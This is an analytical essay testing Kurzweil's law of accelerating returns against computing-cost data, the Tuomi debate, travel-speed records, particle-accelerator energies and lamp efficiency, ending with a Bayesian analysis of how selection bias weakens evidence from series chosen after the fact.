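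They then compared this curve with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, whose date they estimated from the data. In all six series, a constant exponential also did worse than the curve with a break. They compared the remaining three curves using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The curve with a break scored better than the λ curve in five of the six series, and the λ curve scored better than Kurzweil's double exponential in four, but the differences were too small for them to rank the three.

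The statistics are firm evidence against a single steady rate of growth over the whole period, but they give little indication of what happened instead. Nagy and colleagues were reluctant to read much into the breaks. They worried that if a trend can change once for no stated reason, it could change again, which makes the model a poor guide to the future. Nordhaus treats his break as a real event. His reading seems more natural for computing, where there is an obvious candidate for the cause. Engineers started building computers from electronic switches, which have no moving parts, at just that time. This explanation does not necessarily apply to cables or storage.

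The choice between the two readings hardly affects short-term forecasts. Kurzweil's formula gives growth of 0.25 orders of magnitude a year in 2000. If growth had stayed at that rate, performance in 2020 would be lower than his accelerating curve predicts by a factor of less than five. By 2050 the factor would be about 50,000. The data up to 2001 aren't enough to choose between these forecasts, but Kurzweil's dates for human-level and later superhuman computing depend on the faster one.

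The choice also affects how much history supports the idea of succession. If growth accelerated smoothly for a century, all four of Kurzweil's transitions belong to one trend. If there was a break in the 1940s, the fast trend covers only about sixty years of Nordhaus's data and two of the transitions, from tubes to transistors and from transistors to integrated circuits.

### The dispute between Tuomi and Kurzweil

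The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi doubted the data themselves. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), he argued that Moore's law had never described the chip industry accurately and had survived because people kept changing what it meant. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, wrote that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chips and a doubling every two years. In the 1980s writers began to quote a doubling time of 18 months, and by the 1990s many applied that figure to processor performance or to computing power at a fixed cost.

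In 2003 Tuomi turned to Kurzweil's wider claim, and Nanotechnology Now's *Technological Acceleration* announced a debate between them at a conference at Stanford that year. They disagreed about some individual machines and about what a computer's price means.

Tuomi's smallest objection concerned the price that Kurzweil had assigned to the IBM 7090, a transistor mainframe introduced in 1959. Customers often leased such machines, and configurations varied, so there was no single correct price. Even if Tuomi is right, this would do little damage to Kurzweil's general argument, because the century-long trend would barely change. If the price were wrong by a factor of ten, the 7090 would move by 3.3 doublings on the chart, but the average level of all 49 machines would shift by only about 5 per cent. Such an error could matter more for Kurzweil's estimate of growth between 1950 and 1966, which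 depends on fewer machines.

Charles Babbage's calculating engine is a more serious problem, because Kurzweil places it around 1900, at the start of the chart, where a point strongly affects the slope. Babbage designed his engines in the first half of the nineteenth century, and, as Nordhaus notes, no one built either the Difference Engine or the more ambitious Analytical Engine during his lifetime. Others did sell machines derived from the simpler design. Shape of Code's *Why did organizations fund the creation of the first computers?* describes the engines of the Swede Per Georg Scheutz, who began work in 1837. Neither fact justifies a point at 1900. An unbuilt machine doesn't belong on a chart of what people could buy, and if the chart is meant to show what inventors could design, the date is more than half a century too late. Tuomi was right about this mistake, which affects the part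 of the chart that was already weakest.

Tuomi also objected that theoretical speeds ignore the time a machine spends out of order, which mattered particularly for tube computers. According to a comment on Shape of Code's *relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s* (2023), machines such as ENIAC, the American tube computer completed in 1945, were calculating for only 50 to 60 per cent of the day. Correcting for this would lower ENIAC's position by about one doubling, or two to three years of progress at the rate Kurzweil gives. It would also make the growth after ENIAC slightly faster, since later computers were more reliable, so the objection doesn't weaken Kurzweil's case overall.

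On doubling times the result is more mixed. Tuomi concluded that none of the common versions of Moore's law had held over recent decades, and the history of the law gives him a strong case. When Moore revised his forecast in 1975, he traced the growth in components since 1959 to three sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger, and components had become small enough to fit about 32 times as many into the same area. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. Moore credited the remaining factor of 100 to clever design of circuits and devices, and he thought engineers had nearly exhausted it. He therefore expected growth to slow down. Kurzweil treated the revision as a mere correction to the original estimate, but Tuomi's reading fits Moore's reasoning better. (Tuomi also found that Moore's arithmetic assumed a chip with 64,000 components, when the memory chip he was describing held 16,384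 bits.)

Yet Kurzweil's doubling time for computing power per dollar is about right for the years after 1985. Nordhaus finds that the cost of computing power halved roughly every year in that period, and that from 1982 to 2001 computer performance grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. Kurzweil's figures are far off for the years before 1945, and his sequence of doubling times (three years, then two, then one) doesn't show the slower growth of the 1970s.

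The most important disagreement is about hedonic price indexes. Economists build these by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature of a computer, such as its memory or disk, and then tracking the price of a machine with a fixed set of features. Tuomi relied on this kind of evidence, which shows prices falling much more slowly than Kurzweil's figures do. A few years later, Nordhaus compared the two kinds of measure. The US government's index for computers and peripherals, adjusted for general inflation, fell by 18.7 per cent a year between 1969 and 2004. An academic index for personal computers fell by 38.3 per cent a year in the 1990s. Nordhaus's own measure of the price of computing power fell by 50.7 per cent a year between 1969 and 2005. The price halves every 3.7 years at the government index's rate and every 1.4 years at Nordhaus's. Over 35 years, the two rates produce prices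 that differ by a factor of roughly 70,000.

Nordhaus gives two reasons for the gap. First, the official indexes track component prices and do not measure performance directly. Second, computers came to do much more than compute. In late 2005 the processor accounted for $218 of the $809 price of a Dell desktop. The rest paid for things like the disk, ports, software and case, whose prices were falling more slowly. The second reason explains only a small part of the gap. In Nordhaus's example, leaving out the extras raises the yearly price decline from 45 to 48 per cent.

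Which measure is better depends on the question. A good hedonic index is better for estimating how much computers have benefited their owners, because few people value a computer in proportion to its raw speed. Kurzweil's claim is about calculations per dollar, so a direct measure of performance is the right test, and Tuomi's evidence doesn't refute the trend. But that evidence does limit what Kurzweil can infer from the trend, because a millionfold gain in calculations per dollar doesn't amount to a millionfold gain in anything buyers care about.

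### Whether the old technologies stalled first

In the caption to his chart, Kurzweil writes that each time one paradigm "runs out of steam, another picks up the pace". The dates in Nordhaus's sample provide a rough check on this claim about the order of events.

| Technology | Dates of the machines in Nordhaus's sample |
|---|---|
| Mechanical | About 1623–1945 |
| Electromechanical | 1902–1950 |
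| Relays | 1939–1944 |
| Vacuum tubes | 1942–1961 |
| Transistors | 1956–1979 |
| Microprocessors | 1971 onwards |

These are the dates of the machines he happened to include, and a technology can outlast them. *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think*, Edmund Berkeley's popular 1949 account of the new computers, describes a relay calculator from Bell Laboratories alongside ENIAC. It also covers a Harvard machine built by IBM and an analogue machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

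Even allowing for this, relays led for only a very short time. The first tube machine in the sample came three years after the first relay machine. A relay switches by moving a piece of metal, so relays would have reached a limit fairly soon, but tubes overtook them before anyone had spent much time looking for it. Electromechanical calculators stayed in use throughout. It is hard to see three successive S-curves here, each flattening before the next one rises.

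Kurzweil's own example of the relay paradigm shows how much relay and electronic computing overlapped. He cites "Turing's relay-based 'Robinson' machine that cracked the Nazi enigma code", but the Heath Robinson was developed in Britain under Max Newman, not Alan Turing, and its target was the Lorenz teleprinter cipher. Turing's work on Enigma led to a different electromechanical machine, the bombe. Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, describes a machine that matches the Heath Robinson as a specialised counting device that read two loops of paper tape optically at about 2,000 characters a second. It combined relays with electronics and was the forerunner of Colossus, which used tubes on a much larger scale. These corrections don't change Kurzweil's chart much, but a machine that used both technologies is an odd example of a relay era that ended before the electronic one began.

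There is no sign of a general stall before the transistor either. The cost of computing power fell quickly, and at almost the same rate, in the decades before and after 1955, and transistor machines entered the sample in 1956. Tubes may have been approaching a limit, as Kurzweil says, but if so, transistors replaced them before it slowed the overall trend. Bell Laboratories had also wanted a replacement for tubes and relays in telephone equipment, so the search for one didn't depend on computer builders reaching a limit.

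The best candidate for a stall is the slowdown after about 1965. The yearly fall in cost shrank from 42.5 per cent to 36.3 per cent, and then to 21.6 per cent between 1975 and 1985. Nordhaus could not work out the slowdown's timing or cause. Even in the slowest period, the cost of computing power still halved about every three years. That would be very fast progress in most industries, so the slowdown was not a stall in the ordinary sense.

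Part of the slowdown may also come from a change in the mix of machines. The memory of the typical computer in Nordhaus's sample halved between the 1970s and the 1980s because small, cheap personal computers were joining the sample and pulling down the averages. A commenter on Shape of Code recalls that computers became cheaper but not faster in the ten years between two well-known machines of the period. Performance per dollar should capture that kind of progress, but the chained measures may do so imperfectly when the typical machine changes so much. The underlying technology was still the integrated circuit when growth picked up again after 1985, so if this was a stall, it ended through improvement within the paradigm, without a successor technology.

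The one long period of slow progress came before the war, when mechanical calculators improved very slowly for decades until electronics took over. This fits Kurzweil's pattern less well than it first appears, because the successor technology had been available for most of that time. Shape of Code recounts that inventors had vacuum tubes from 1904 and used them widely for analogue signals decades before anyone built a tube computer. Sales of office calculators grew rapidly in those years even though the machines improved little, so their makers had little commercial reason to attempt anything as expensive as an electronic machine.

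The Second World War created an urgent demand for ballistic tables and other long calculations, and governments paid for machines to produce them. *Reckoners*, a history of the first computers, notes that as late as 1950 the military controlled every large computer in America except one, and that designers therefore made them as large and fast as they could. The jump in the 1940s thus reflects both a surge in spending and a better switch, and a chart of performance against time can't separate the two. Tubes replaced mechanical calculation some forty years after they were invented, when a customer appeared who needed speed at almost any price.

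## Speed, particle accelerators and lighting: other trends that crossed technologies

The speed of travel, the energy of particle accelerators and the efficiency of lamps all rose through a succession of technologies, much as computing did. All three trends have since slowed sharply or stopped, or soon must, so they show what can happen after a series of successful transitions, which the computing series up to 2001 could not show.

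### The Air Force's speed curve

In 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted record speeds against time to persuade people that spaceflight was close. The rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described the curve in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961). He started with people walking and running, then added horses, sailing ships, trains, aeroplanes and rockets. Each kind of vehicle got faster quickly, then levelled off near a practical limit, and the next jump in speed came from a vehicle built on a different principle. Some of his early figures are poor. He gives ships a speed of 40 miles per hour in 1800, well above what even the clippers of the 1850s reached.

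According to Stine, Air Force officers used the curve to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and, soon afterwards, escape speed, which is enough to leave the Earth for good. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957. A Soviet probe reached escape speed in January 1959, and astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969.

Experts' forecasts were much worse for a while. According to the introduction to Stine's article, the director of a leading planetarium, writing shortly after Sputnik, expected a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. At the start of 1958, *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion and put the first crewed satellite between 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. But in January 1960 *Look* published a new timetable, which correctly put people in orbit by the end of 1961 and on the Moon between 1967 and 1969.

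The curve's success is less impressive than it seems. Stine wrote his account some three years after Sputnik, when everyone knew which forecast had come true. The forecast also can't have come from a constant growth rate in aircraft speeds. Kevin Kelly's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, which retells the story, gives the air speed record as 60 km/h in 1905 and 1,215 km/h in 1953. Speed therefore doubled about every 11 years, and at that rate an aircraft would have reached orbital speed, about 28,000 km/h, around 2003. To arrive at 1957, the forecasters would have needed to use a curve that bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale or include rockets in their data.

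Rockets already existed in 1953, although Kelly writes that none of the necessary technology did. In 1949 American engineers had launched a small rocket from the top of a captured V-2, and it reached more than 8,000 km/h, over a quarter of orbital speed. Both superpowers wanted long-range missiles, and in 1955 both announced that they would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. These plans explain the date of Sputnik better than the history of horses and trains does. The curve was still of some use, because it drew planners' attention to a new kind of vehicle that most experts doubted at the time.

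Stine then extended the curve further. It turned upwards on every scale he tried, so he concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He had no idea how, but he inferred from the curve that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming, probably within a few years. The general law relies on this same inference, from the shape of a past trend to the arrival of an unknown successor. From other curves, Stine concluded that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces, and that people born after 2000 would live forever unless they had an accident.

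In an online discussion where he posted a passage from his book *The Spike*, Damien Broderick (1997) called Stine's trends "idle curves" that joined four or five quite different histories. That seems right for speed, since rockets beat aeroplanes' records but didn't replace them for carrying passengers between cities.

### Travel after Apollo

The crew of Apollo 10 set the human speed record, about 39,900 km/h, on their way back from the Moon in May 1969, and it still stands. Artemis II took four astronauts round the Moon in April 2026 and came close. NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* quotes NASA officials who put its top speed at 39,692 km/h, about 210 km/h short of the record. James Felton's *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records, But Afterwards?* gives a slightly lower figure. Earlier briefings had led people to expect a new record, but Felton explains that NASA chose a gentler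 re-entry because the heat shield had come back damaged from an uncrewed test flight in 2022.

Between 1905 and 1969, the speed record for crewed vehicles doubled every 6.8 years on average. If it had kept doubling at that rate, it would now be about 13 million km/h, or more than 1 per cent of the speed of light.

Apollo 10 and Artemis II reached nearly the same speed because anything that falls to Earth from the Moon's distance arrives at about 11 kilometres per second, whatever rocket sent it there. A crew would have to come back from somewhere farther away, or use a lot of fuel, to go much faster. The fuel is a serious obstacle. A rocket's gain in speed is

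Δv = u · ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of the exhaust and m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass before and after it burns its fuel. The best chemical engines have an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second. A gain of 11 kilometres per second then requires a rocket that weighs 11.5 times as much full as empty. For 22 kilometres per second the ratio is 133, and for 44 it is nearly 18,000. Exponential growth in speed would need much faster growth in the size of rockets, unless engineers found a better exhaust.

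Crewed spaceflight did have a potential successor technology. American engineers ran nuclear rocket engines with roughly twice that exhaust speed on test stands in the 1960s. The government cancelled the programme in 1973 because Congress was cutting NASA's budget and nobody was going to pay for a trip to Mars, the main reason to want such an engine.

Interest in faster aircraft faded in the same way. The X-15, an experimental rocket plane, reached 4,520 mph (7,274 km/h) in 1967, which the Air Force Flight Test Center's *October 3, 1967* describes as still the highest speed of any crewed aeroplane. Angela Woolen's *Mission Possible* recounts how two Air Force officers set the jet record in July 1976 by flying an SR-71 spy plane at 2,193 mph (3,529 km/h). According to 19FortyFive (2026), no crewed aircraft with air-breathing engines had beaten that record by 2026, and the SR-71 came under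 growing scrutiny for its running costs in the late 1980s. The top speed available to airline passengers fell in 2003, when the supersonic airliner Concorde retired.

Uncrewed probes kept getting faster. The Parker Solar Probe passed the Sun at 692,000 km/h on 24 December 2024, making it the fastest human-made object ever, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *Parker Solar Probe Makes History With Closest Pass to the Sun* (2024). NASA reported in 2026 that the probe had matched that speed on five later passes and would continue to do so.

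Parker's speed is weaker evidence for the trend than it appears. The probe got most of its speed by falling towards the Sun, after flybys of Venus had bent its path inwards. Engineers also measure its speed relative to the Sun, and by that standard a person standing on the Earth is travelling at about 107,000 km/h. Progress has been slow even among solar probes. Helios 2 reached about 253,000 km/h in 1976, and the record took 48 years to grow by a factor of 2.7, which is a doubling every 33 years.

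### The Livingston curve

Particle accelerators give charged particles high energies so that physicists can study their collisions. The American physicist M. Stanley Livingston, who helped Ernest Lawrence build the first cyclotrons in the early 1930s, later plotted the energy of the best machines against their date. The astronomer Ron Ekers (2009), in *Big and Small*, describes the result as Kurzweil describes computing, with an exponential envelope that rose ten-billion-fold in 60 years. Palmer, in *High Energy Colliders*, puts the rate at a factor of about 33 per decade, or a doubling every two years.

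The limits on each type of accelerator are unusually well understood. The table gives energies in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it is accelerated through one volt, and MeV, GeV and TeV stand for a million, a billion and a trillion electronvolts.

| Technology | Early or leading example | Energy of each particle | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-voltage generator | Cambridge, 1932 | 0.7 MeV | Sparks through the air or insulation |
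| Cyclotron | Berkeley, 1930s | 1 to 20 MeV | Fast particles fall out of step |
| Synchrocyclotron | Berkeley, 1946 onwards | Hundreds of MeV | Weight of the magnet |
| Synchrotron | Brookhaven, 1952 | 3 GeV | Wide beams need bulky magnets |
| Strong-focusing synchrotron | CERN, 1959 | 28 GeV | Most of the energy is wasted on a fixed target |
| Collider | CERN, 1971, to the present | 31 GeV to 6.8 TeV | Length and cost of the ring |

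In a cyclotron, particles spiral outwards in a constant magnetic field while an alternating voltage pushes them twice on each turn. At speeds well below that of light, every turn takes the same time, so the voltage can alternate at a fixed rate. As particles approach the speed of light, their effective mass increases, so each turn takes longer and the pushes come at the wrong moment. The synchrocyclotron corrected this by lowering the voltage's frequency during the acceleration, but it still needed a solid magnet as wide as the whole spiral. In a synchrotron, the magnetic field rises as the particles speed up, which keeps them on a circle of fixed size, so engineers only had to put magnets around the ring. Strong focusing used alternating magnets to squeeze the beam, which allowed the magnets to be much smaller.

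This is a better case for succession than computing in one respect. The physical limit that stopped each machine is clear, the next machine got around that limit, and the rate of growth stayed about the same for decades.

Part of the ten-billion-fold gain comes from the way the chart treats colliders, though. When a moving proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forwards. If two beams meet head-on, nearly all of it is available for the collision. Palmer therefore plots a collider's equivalent beam energy, the energy a single beam would need to produce the same collisions by hitting protons at rest. At high energies this is

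E_eq = E² / (2mc²),

where E is the collision energy and mc², the rest energy of a proton, is 0.938 GeV. Because of the square, a collider that doubles its collision energy moves up the chart by a factor of four. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons at 13.6 TeV. On the Livingston scale that becomes about 100,000 TeV. Compared with an early cyclotron's 1.22 MeV, the gain is 80 billion on this scale, but the energy of the particles themselves has risen less than ten-million-fold.

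The larger figure reflects a real gain, since colliding beams gave physicists access to collisions that would otherwise have needed enormous machines. But the slope depends on which energy one plots.

Larger machines account for much of the remaining gain in energy. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* (2018) notes that accelerators became about 30,000 times larger over a century, while better technology contributed only a factor of 100 to 1,000. Even so, the successor technologies made the growth in size possible, because nobody could have afforded a cyclotron magnet several kilometres across.

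Fermi provided an early test of the trend in 1954, when he used the curve to imagine an accelerator with a ring around the whole Earth. *The International Linear Collider* (2007) records his forecast that it could be built in 1994 for $170 billion. Its beam would have hit a fixed target with a collision energy of about 3 TeV. In 1994 the best machine was the Tevatron near Chicago, which reached 1.8 TeV, only about three years behind the Livingston line. The Tevatron was about six kilometres around and cost a tiny fraction of Fermi's figure, because engineers had since learned to collide beams and to build magnets from superconductors, which carry current without resistance. Someone who extrapolated the trend in 1954, without knowing which methods would continue it, would have forecast well for forty years.

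### Why accelerators left the line

The trend broke around the year for which Fermi had made his forecast. *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) dates a drastic slowdown in maximum collision energy to the early 1990s. If energy had kept growing at Palmer's rate from the Tevatron's first 1.8 TeV collisions for physics in 1987, it would have reached 13.6 TeV around 1999 and about 1,600 TeV in 2026. The LHC reached 13.6 TeV in 2022.

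For a ring of magnets, the beam energy in GeV is roughly 0.3 times the magnetic field in tesla times the bending radius in metres. The LHC has fields of 8.3 tesla and a bending radius of 2.8 kilometres, which gives about 7 TeV per beam. Even with magnets twice as strong, a 1,600-TeV collider would need a ring more than 1,000 kilometres in circumference. High energies are even harder to reach in a ring with electrons, because they radiate energy as they turn. The loss per lap rises with the fourth power of their energy, so doubling the energy in the same ring means replacing sixteen times as much on each lap. Several proposed electron accelerators are therefore straight.

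Each of these obstacles looks like one that a successor might overcome, but the trend broke in the 1990s because of a funding decision. The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas would have reached 40 TeV with magnets much like the Tevatron's, keeping accelerators on the trend line until about 2005. Congress cancelled it in 1993, after the government had spent about $2 billion and estimates of the total had passed $11 billion. *Modern and Future Colliders* (2020) lists two other hadron colliders that their backers abandoned after construction had started, one on Long Island and one in Russia.

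Accelerators kept getting cheaper per unit of collision energy. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* reports that construction cost per GeV of collision energy fell from 60 million Swiss francs for CERN's 1959 synchrotron to 0.3 million for the LHC, in 2008 prices. That is a 200-fold fall, or a halving every six or seven years. But for equivalent beam energy to double every two years, collision energy has to double every four. At those rates, the cost of a new machine has to double about every ten or eleven years, and no government budget can sustain that growth for long.

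Ekers, following the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, describes how physicists and astronomers coped with rising costs. When an individual could no longer pay, an institution did, then a nation, and finally a group of nations. Each step raised the limit on resources. A group of nations already funds CERN, so there is no obvious larger funder to turn to next. Price listed three outcomes for a field that reaches a limit: it becomes chaotic, it dies out, or a reorganisation or new technology starts another period of exponential growth. Ekers simplified this to the conclusion that all active fields must still be growing exponentially. Particle physics is a counterexample, because it remains very active three decades after departing from its exponential trend.

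Collider physics survived partly by producing far more collisions per second, rather than by raising their energy. *Future Colliders for Particle Physics* says that the LHC delivers more collisions every year than all earlier hadron colliders did in their whole operating lives. Some electron colliders went back to lower energies to study rare processes. *Prospects for Colliders and Collider Physics to the 1 PeV Energy Scale* (2000) adds that physicists care more about ratios of particle masses than about differences. By that standard, even exponential growth in energy had produced only a steady rate of progress in physics.

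Burton Richter, who had worked on colliders since 1957, warned in *High Energy Colliding Beams; What Is Their Future?* (2014) that the field could price itself out of the market unless colliders became much cheaper to build. In *A Phenomenological Cost Model for High Energy Particle Accelerators* (2014), Vladimir Shiltsev fitted a simple formula to the costs of 17 large facilities. The energy-related part of the cost grows with the square root of energy, so a hundredfold rise in energy multiplies that part by ten. This growth is slow by the standards of most industries, but still too fast for the old trend to continue. *High energy particle colliders* (2012) predicted that any collider built after 2030 would have to cost less than about $10 billion and fit within about 10 kilometres.

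Plasma acceleration, which physicists proposed in 1979, is the candidate most likely to meet those limits. A laser pulse or a bunch of particles shoots through ionised gas and pushes the gas's electrons aside. This creates a wave behind it with very strong electric fields, which can accelerate the particles that follow. In 2024 researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported accelerating electrons to 9.2 GeV in 30 centimetres. The superconducting cavities designed for the International Linear Collider, a proposed conventional machine, would need about 300 metres for the same gain.

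A thousandfold improvement in acceleration per metre is what one would hope for from a successor, but it improves only one component of a collider. A 1-TeV electron collider needs 500 GeV in each beam, which would take more than fifty such stages in a row. Each stage has to receive a bunch of particles thinner than a hair from the previous stage without degrading it, thousands of times a second. Positrons, the electron's antiparticles, are harder to accelerate in plasma than electrons. By 2026 nobody had built a collider this way. Strong focusing, by comparison, went from invention in 1952 to a working machine at CERN in seven years.

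### Light from candles to LEDs

Lamps improved much more slowly than computers or accelerators, but the lighting data cover a longer period, and physicists can calculate the upper limit on a lamp's efficiency. Nordhaus, whose computing data the previous section used, compiled the lighting data in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He measured efficiency in lumens per watt. A lumen is a unit of light weighted by the human eye's sensitivity to each colour, and an old 60-watt bulb gave about 800 lumens. The LED figures in the table are later than his data.

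| Light source | Date | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Tallow candle | 1800 | 0.08 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 1815–1845 | 0.13 |
| Gas flame | 1875–1885 | 0.25 |
| Gas mantle | 1885–1895 | 0.6 |
| Edison's carbon filament | 1883 | 2.6 |
| Tungsten filament | 1920 | 12 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp | 1992 | 68 |
| White LED, laboratory | 2014 | 303 |
| LED bulb on sale | 2021 | 210 |

From the tallow candle to the 2021 bulb, efficiency rose about 2,800-fold, which is a doubling every 19 years. The price of light fell even further than Nordhaus's efficiencies alone would imply, because energy became cheaper relative to wages. In 1800 an American had to work more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, slightly more than that 60-watt bulb gives in an hour. In 1992 it took less than half a second. (His prices cover fuel and electricity, not the lamps.)

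The table makes the switch to electric light look smoother than it was, because Nordhaus counts the electricity that reaches the lamp, not the coal burned to generate it. If a power station of the 1880s turned 3 per cent of its coal's energy into electricity, Edison's lamp produced about 0.08 lumens per watt of coal, no better than a tallow candle. Customers had other reasons to like it, such as the absence of soot and open flames. Electric light became more fuel-efficient than gas later, as filaments and power stations improved.

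The tungsten bulb's efficiency then stalled for sixty years. Nordhaus puts it at 11.8 lumens per watt in 1920 and 12.0 in 1980. A filament glows because it is hot, and at any temperature that tungsten can survive, it emits most of its energy as invisible infrared radiation. Manufacturers introduced a successor, the fluorescent tube, in 1938. It passes a current through mercury vapour to make ultraviolet light, which a coating turns into visible light. Fluorescent tubes were several times as efficient as filaments, so the envelope kept rising. Offices and factories adopted them, but most households stuck with the bulb because they preferred its colour and its low price.

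LEDs produce light directly in a semiconductor, without first producing heat or ultraviolet. The invention of a bright blue LED in the early 1990s made white LEDs possible, because a coating can convert some of the blue light to yellow and the mixture looks white. The first commercial white LEDs, in 1996, gave about 5 lumens per watt. In 2014 the American company Cree announced a laboratory device that gave 303 lumens per watt, so the best result had doubled about every three years. Since then, progress has mainly been in bringing products closer to the laboratory results.

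The definition of the lumen sets a maximum of 683 lumens per watt, for pure green light. White light also needs some red and blue, to which the eye is less sensitive, so its maximum is between about 250 and 370, depending on the tint and on how faithfully the light has to show colours. Cree's device was already within that range. A bulb giving 210 lumens per watt can improve by a factor of 1.8 at most, which is less than one more doubling. No future kind of lamp can exceed this limit and still give light that people accept as white. Low-pressure sodium lamps, long used in street lighting, reached almost 200 lumens per watt decades before LEDs did, but everything under them looks yellow or grey.

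The price of light can still fall, because the price of electricity has no comparable floor. A bulb that produces 100 lumens per watt uses 10 watt-hours to give 1,000 lumen-hours. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.17 cents, or about 0.07 cents in 1992 money, compared with Nordhaus's figure of 0.12 cents for the compact fluorescent lamp in 1992.

### Different endings

Money would have helped in two of these cases. Congress could have extended the Livingston line by another decade by finishing the Texas collider, and a government that wanted to send people to Mars could have revived the nuclear rocket. More money would not have helped with lighting, because the efficiency of white light has a physical limit.

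The endings also differ in how easy they were to foresee. Engineers could calculate the limit for lamps from the sensitivity of the eye long before anyone invented the white LED. For accelerators, the warning was the rising cost of each new record, even as the cost per GeV fell. The end of the trend in crewed spaceflight was the hardest to foresee. Spending on Apollo peaked years before the first landing, but the speed curve was at its steepest just before it went flat. Someone looking only at the chart in 1969 would have had no reason to expect a record that would last more than half a century.

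Of the three trends, accelerators are the hardest to reconcile with Kurzweil's general law. Defenders can reply that few people wanted to travel faster than Apollo 10, and that lamps are already close to their physical limits. But physicists still want higher energies and have spent decades working on successors to current accelerators. Defenders could instead use cost per GeV, which improved through several technologies, but that measure has had no new data point at the energy frontier since the LHC opened in 2008.

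The remaining defence is to restrict the law to information technology. One reason to do so, from Kelly, is that the lasting exponential trends he found all came from making things smaller, whereas making aircraft faster or structures bigger takes more energy. This explanation fits speed and accelerators well, but LEDs are a problem for it because they are small semiconductor devices made in much the same way as chips. Their best efficiency grew exponentially for nearly two decades, though more slowly than chips improved, until the laboratory record approached the most light a watt can produce.

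## What a series chosen afterwards can prove

Accelerators and crewed vehicles left their trends after several successful handovers from one technology to the next, while computing stayed on its trend. If people were looking for a trend that had survived, finding one in computing is unsurprising. How much the computing series proves about succession therefore depends on how people chose it.

### Four handovers in a row

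Let p be the chance that a successor arrives on time when a technology reaches its limits. Suppose for now that p is the same for every technology and that handovers are independent. Kurzweil's five paradigms involve four handovers, so the chance that all four succeed is p⁴.

Bayes' theorem turns this into an estimate of p. It starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each value of p seems before anyone looks at the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, the chance of the data for each value of p, and rescaling gives the updated distribution, or posterior. A uniform prior treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, so its mean is 1/2. If someone had chosen computing in advance and then seen four handovers succeed, the likelihood would be p⁴ and the posterior 5p⁴, with a mean of

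∫₀¹ p · 5p⁴ dp = 5/6.

This is also the chance that the next handover succeeds. But four successes are a small sample, so the central 95 per cent of the posterior runs from 0.48 to almost 1.

If someone chose computing because its trend had survived, the series would be unbroken whatever the value of p. The likelihood would be 1 for every p, so the posterior would be the same as the prior.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose someone looks through N candidate series, each with four handovers, and displays an unbroken one. The chance that at least one is unbroken is

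L(p) = 1 − (1 − p⁴)^N.

If N is 200 and p is 0.5, the expected number of unbroken series is 200/16, or about 12, and the chance of finding none is about 1 in 400,000. Finding at least one is almost certain whether p is 0.5 or 0.9, so it doesn't help distinguish between them. It is evidence only against very small values of p, since the chance of finding an unbroken series is 27 per cent if p is 0.2 and 2 per cent if p is 0.1.

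| Number of candidates searched | Mean of p afterwards | Chance that p is above one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (chosen in advance) | 0.83 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.73 | 89% |
| 200 | 0.62 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 60% |
| No limit (chosen because it survived) | 0.50 | 50% |

A searcher can avoid most of this loss by also reporting the series that broke. If 12 of the 200 series are unbroken, p is probably close to 0.5. If 100 are unbroken, it is about 0.84.

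The assumption that p is the same everywhere suits Kurzweil's general law better than a forecast for computing alone. If 200 people each toss a fair coin four times, about 12 of them get four heads, and each of those still has a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. But if the coins are biased by different amounts, the people who get four heads are more likely than the others to have coins that favour heads. Similarly, successors may be easier to find for some functions than for others, perhaps because there is more room to make the devices smaller. In the extreme case, where each function has its own p, drawn independently from the uniform distribution, the mean of p for a surviving series is again 5/6, even if someone picked the series because it survived.

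So selection weakens the evidence for the general law the most. Computing's record is still some evidence about computing, but how much depends on how widely functions differ, and we can't learn that from a single series.

### The choices that can come afterwards

N is larger than the number of functions someone looks at, because each function can yield many series. Ten measures, five starting dates and four end dates make 200 combinations, but these overlap so much that they amount to far fewer independent candidates.

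The growth rate can depend heavily on which measure is chosen. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, instructions per second per dollar have grown tenfold about every 5 years since the 1940s. Floating-point operations per second per dollar, which count arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, have taken about 7.7 years to grow tenfold. Over seventy years, the faster rate produces about 80,000 times as much growth as the slower one.

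Other measures slow down while the main one continues. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Rieber quotes figures showing that manufacturers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled chip capacity every three years for two decades, but doubled it only once between 2006 and 2010. Someone who wanted to argue that information technology was slowing could have chosen memory as the measure.

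A defender can also change the function when a trend stalls. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, accepts that transport is "resting at the top of an S-curve", and explains that communication technologies now meet many of the needs that people used to travel for. A video call can indeed replace a business trip. But if defenders can switch to a different function whenever one stalls, then the stall in travel speeds after Apollo doesn't count against the law, and it is hard to think of a stall that would. The explanation would be more convincing if someone had proposed in 1960 to measure transport and communication together.

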